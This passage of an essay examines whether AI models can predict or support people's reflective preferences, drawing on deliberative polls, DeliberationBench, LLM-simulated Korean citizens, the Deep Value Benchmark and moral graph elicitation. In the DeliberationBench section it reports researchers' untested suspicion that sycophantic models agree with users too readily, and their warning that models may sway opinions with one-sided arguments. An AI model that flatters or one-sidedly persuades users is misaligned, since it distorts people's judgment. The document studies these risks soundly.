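| Panel's opinion | Before any information | After a three-day session |
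|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| Halt construction | 27.6% | 39.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% |
| Resume, among those who took a side | 57.0% | 59.2% |

Most of the visible change came from undecided people making up their minds. They seem to have divided in much the same way as everyone else, so using the panel's initial balance between the two sides as a prediction of its final balance would have produced an error of only two points. The reflection gap can therefore be small for a whole population.

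Deliberation can change individuals' views a lot even when the population's average barely moves. If three people start at 2, 5 and 8 on an opinion scale and end at 8, 5 and 2, the average stays at 5 even though two of them have swapped positions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for this reshuffling in two online deliberative polls about technology (6,342 and 1,529 people). They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order from most opposed to most in favour, and falls as people change places. The correlation was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. So deliberation rearranged who agreed with whom, and a model that predicted only the average would miss this.

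### Approval inside the discussion

A deliberative poll only approximates people's considered wishes. *Deliberative Distortions?* defines "full-consideration" attitudes as the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. A few days with briefing papers fall well short of that. Participants also deliberate in front of people whose good opinion they may want. For example, if Joan's town held a deliberative poll on care for the elderly, someone in her discussion group might know her aunt.

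Goyal and colleagues studied this kind of influence in a third poll, in which 617 participants from American colleges met in 116 small groups. The researchers used a language model to grade 6,232 statements on how much each supported the proposal under discussion, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it added anything new. When a group voiced more support for a proposal, its members moved further towards that proposal in the final survey. This pattern was slightly weaker among members who had said nothing on the subject.

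People may have changed their opinions to conform, or because they heard good arguments and accepted them. The link between voiced support and opinion change was stronger in groups that justified their statements better. This favours the second explanation, since people who only wanted to fit in would have less reason to care how good the arguments were. But confident and well-educated speakers may justify their views better and also command more deference. The poll had no control group, and Goyal and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause.

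*Deliberative Distortions?* examined a larger body of evidence, 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue in 21 deliberative polls, and its results give some reassurance. On the whole, groups did not become more uniform, move towards the nearer extreme, or drift towards the opinions of their more privileged members. Any of these shifts would have been a sign of social pressure, so their absence makes crude conformity unlikely. But a norm that every participant already shared would not produce any of them.

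A more serious limit in Joan's case is that deliberative polls are about policy. A poll could show whether her neighbours, after some study, would want the council to pay for supported flats, but not whether Joan would want her father to live in one. I know of no comparable body of before-and-after evidence about decisions like hers.

### When people talk to a model

Researchers can also use deliberative polls to test whether talking to a model changes people's minds the way deliberation does. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. Three-quarters of the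 participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

Conversations about the topic lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support through deliberation also tended to gain more after conversations with a model. If there were no real association, one at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time for the political questions (p = 0.02) and 1% for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no sign of an association among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered.

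These p-values do not measure the strength of the association, and Hewitt and colleagues show the correlation coefficients only in charts. In a simple test on the 29 political questions and 36 chatbot questions, correlations of roughly 0.4 would produce such p-values, though the figure could differ if the analysis accounted for related questions moving together. With correlations of that size, the results of conversation and deliberation could still differ on many individual proposals. Hewitt and colleagues add that sampling error in both sets of data probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

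Deliberation reduced disagreement, but conversations with a model did not. The spread of opinions (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points in the original polls, whereas after the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations.

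Two groups' average opinions can shift by the same amount while the spread of opinion narrows in one and widens in the other. Suppose four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Deliberation moves them to 4, 5, 6 and 7, and talking to a model moves them to 2, 4, 7 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but deliberation softened the opponents, while the model only made the supporters more supportive. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy produced something like this, with models agreeing with users more readily than fellow citizens would, but they did not test it. The increase in spread was also not clearly different from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). Goyal and colleagues found that real deliberation sometimes increases the spread too, so a wider spread does not prove that people reflected badly.

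DeliberationBench measures models' influence on people's opinions but doesn't test whether the models can predict where deliberation would lead. A model may move people towards the result of a deliberative poll because it offers many of the same facts and arguments as the briefing papers, even if it couldn't forecast that result. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a model could also move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and for this and other reasons they don't want developers to train models to score well on the test. They also have to assume that another random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

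### When models play the people

In a task closer to prediction, Jang and colleagues had models play the citizens as well as supply the arguments. They began by asking eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 simulated Koreans, each with a demographic profile and a short life story. The main model was GPT-6-sol, and the researchers repeated the survey with five others. All six answered with reasoning mode switched off, which may have lowered their performance.

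Across demographic groups, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 29 percentage points. Some of the errors look like a pull towards approved opinions. For example, 90% of the simulated citizens put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, compared with 68% of real ones. But only 11% preferred tax breaks for families to cash payments, compared with 56% of real people, and neither answer is obviously more respectable. The simulated citizens were also far too alike, as digital twins are. On one of the original questionnaires, two simulated citizens with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices about 46% of the time, compared with between 4% and 8% for two similar real people.

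The researchers then put the simulated citizens into groups of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. Nearly half of them changed sides, and they responded to each other's points more as the debates went on. To test whether the debate caused these changes, the researchers reran it with each citizen seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the first run. The other speakers had some effect on individual groups, but much of the movement happened without them.

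In another version, the researchers added one line to the first speaking prompt reminding each simulated citizen which side it was on. With GPT-6-sol, the share who changed sides fell from about half to almost none. A person who dropped their doubts because of a one-line reminder would not seem to have been reflecting. The transcripts did not show this problem, because debates in which nobody changed sides scored about as well for reasoning and respect as those in which many did.

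### The Shin-Kori poll again

Jang and colleagues compared simulated citizens with the people who deliberated in the 2017 poll. They built 498 of them from the records of real respondents to the first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose records so that the respondents' original opinions matched the panel's, but did not tell the models those opinions. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those taking a side who favoured resuming construction.

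| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

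All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. The simulations missed the final figure by 10 to 29 points, while assuming that nobody would change their mind missed it by two. However, when two real groups, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points at the start, the models usually identified which group was more in favour of resuming.

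When the researchers asked about the poll's outcome directly, without a profile to play, every model correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. But none of them used this information well when playing the citizens.

A further test suggests why the debates went wrong. The researchers showed each simulated citizen an argument against its current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. When they labelled the argument as the citizen's own last statement, between 81% and 93% of citizens switched sides, depending on the model, compared with between 10% and 57% when they attributed it to another participant. Real people rarely reverse their opinions because someone tells them they have already done so.

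The real panel had three days, expert presentations and moderators, while the simulated citizens had only two paragraphs and three short turns each. Five facts also give a model very little information about a person. A model that knew only Joan's age, sex, province, occupation and party would have no way to guess that her father was not an easy man.

### How both studies can be right

DeliberationBench, which seems encouraging, and the Shin-Kori simulation, which seems discouraging, test different abilities. In DeliberationBench, real people supplied their own starting opinions, experience and judgment, and the model only had to give them something worth thinking about. In the simulation, the model had to supply those opinions, experience and judgment too. Jang and colleagues found that their simulated citizens produced varied arguments for both sides, which is what a model needs to do in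 a useful conversation. A model could therefore help people think about nuclear power without being able to predict how they would vote.

The studies also score success differently. Suppose deliberation raises support for three proposals by 1, 0.5 and 0.1 points, while conversations with a model change it by 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The two sets of changes are almost perfectly correlated, although the model moved people the wrong way on the third proposal. DeliberationBench would count this as a success, but a test based on the third proposal alone would count it as a failure. Shin-Kori is like the third proposal, a single question on which the real balance of opinion barely moved.

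Testing every new model on thousands of people is expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to develop simulated users as stand-ins and check them against experimental data. The Korean results suggest that this check is essential, because simulated people can change their minds often and politely for reasons that have little to do with what they have heard.

### Working out what one person cares about

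Predicting Joan's reflection would require some idea of which preferences she would keep. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier step, whether models can identify the values behind a person's choices. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. Its "deep values" include justice, respect for tradition and avoiding harm, and its "shallow preferences" include liking formal or informal language.

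The design joins a value to a surface feature and then separates them. The researchers' own illustration is a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant has seen only these choices. It must now guess whether the patient would prefer a specialist who explains things or a family doctor who doesn't. In the actual test, a model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices between AI tools in which a user always preferred one combination of value and feature to another. Then the researchers swapped the features and asked which option the user would choose. The score is

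rate = predictions that follow the value ÷ all predictions

so a model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family, and showing models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason in writing lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their explanations.

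Every choice the models saw fitted both explanations equally well, so the examples alone could not show whether the user cared about avoiding harm or about formal language. A score of 0.30 therefore does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. The towns whose different private opinions produced identical text posed the same difficulty. When the models were told to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences, the average rose only to 0.33. This result is more informative because the instruction removed the ambiguity about what the researchers wanted.

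The models did far better when they did not have to infer the value. When the researchers stated which value a user preferred, models picked the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for human participants. When the researchers described the two combinations of value and feature, models matched them to the options 99% of the time, compared with 98% for people. These tasks were easier because no surface preference conflicted with the value, but they show that the models understood the values. The models struggled to infer which value lay behind someone's choices. If Joan tells an assistant that her father's independence matters to her, it can probably act on that. If it has only her past choices, it may instead conclude that she likes short emails.

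The models followed a user's value more often when they had rated that value as less popular, so their errors do not look like a preference for conventional values, although this analysis was exploratory. All nine models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones, so the results may be weak evidence about current models. The results also concern the values people had already acted on, and people may weigh those values differently after reflection.

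### Asking people to reflect and recording the result

If models can't reliably predict where a person's reflection would lead, developers could ask people to reflect and train models on what they report. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose a method for this, moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the method as a way to build reflection into how researchers collect and represent values.

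In the trial, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, each chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. Because many people begin with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices, or what someone they admire would notice. It condensed the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. One card included looking for people in the girl's life with more wisdom and experience. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card.

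Next, participants read stories in which an imaginary person moves from acting on one value to acting on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows in the trial. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge that keeping a parent safe is wiser than keeping up appearances, and that asking the parent is wiser still, then asking the parent gains support from both judgments.

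Ranking values with PageRank can bring out the views of people with relevant experience without anyone naming them as experts. A value called "informed autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top under PageRank as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked first.

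Satisfaction is weak evidence that the cards record considered wishes. The typical participant took 15 minutes, which is more thought than most posts receive but much less than Joan's few weeks. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the process is vulnerable to bias in the model, which could most clearly enter through the stories. GPT-4 wrote each story to make a change of values seem a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants could accept or reject the story but did not hear the case for the opposite change. Testing stories in both directions would show how much of the agreement came from the way they were written.

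The desire for approval can also affect the answers. When asked "Did this person become wiser?", someone might give a respectable answer while privately preferring the value that the character left behind. The interviews guard against slogans better than against sincere conformity, because a daughter who has absorbed her town's rule can describe in detail what she attends to when she follows it.

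The trial was about how a chatbot should advise people, so its graph contains standards for an adviser, much like those that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate. A graph about ageing parents might lead an assistant to ask Joan whether she had talked to her father, but the graph would not predict what she would want after talking to him.
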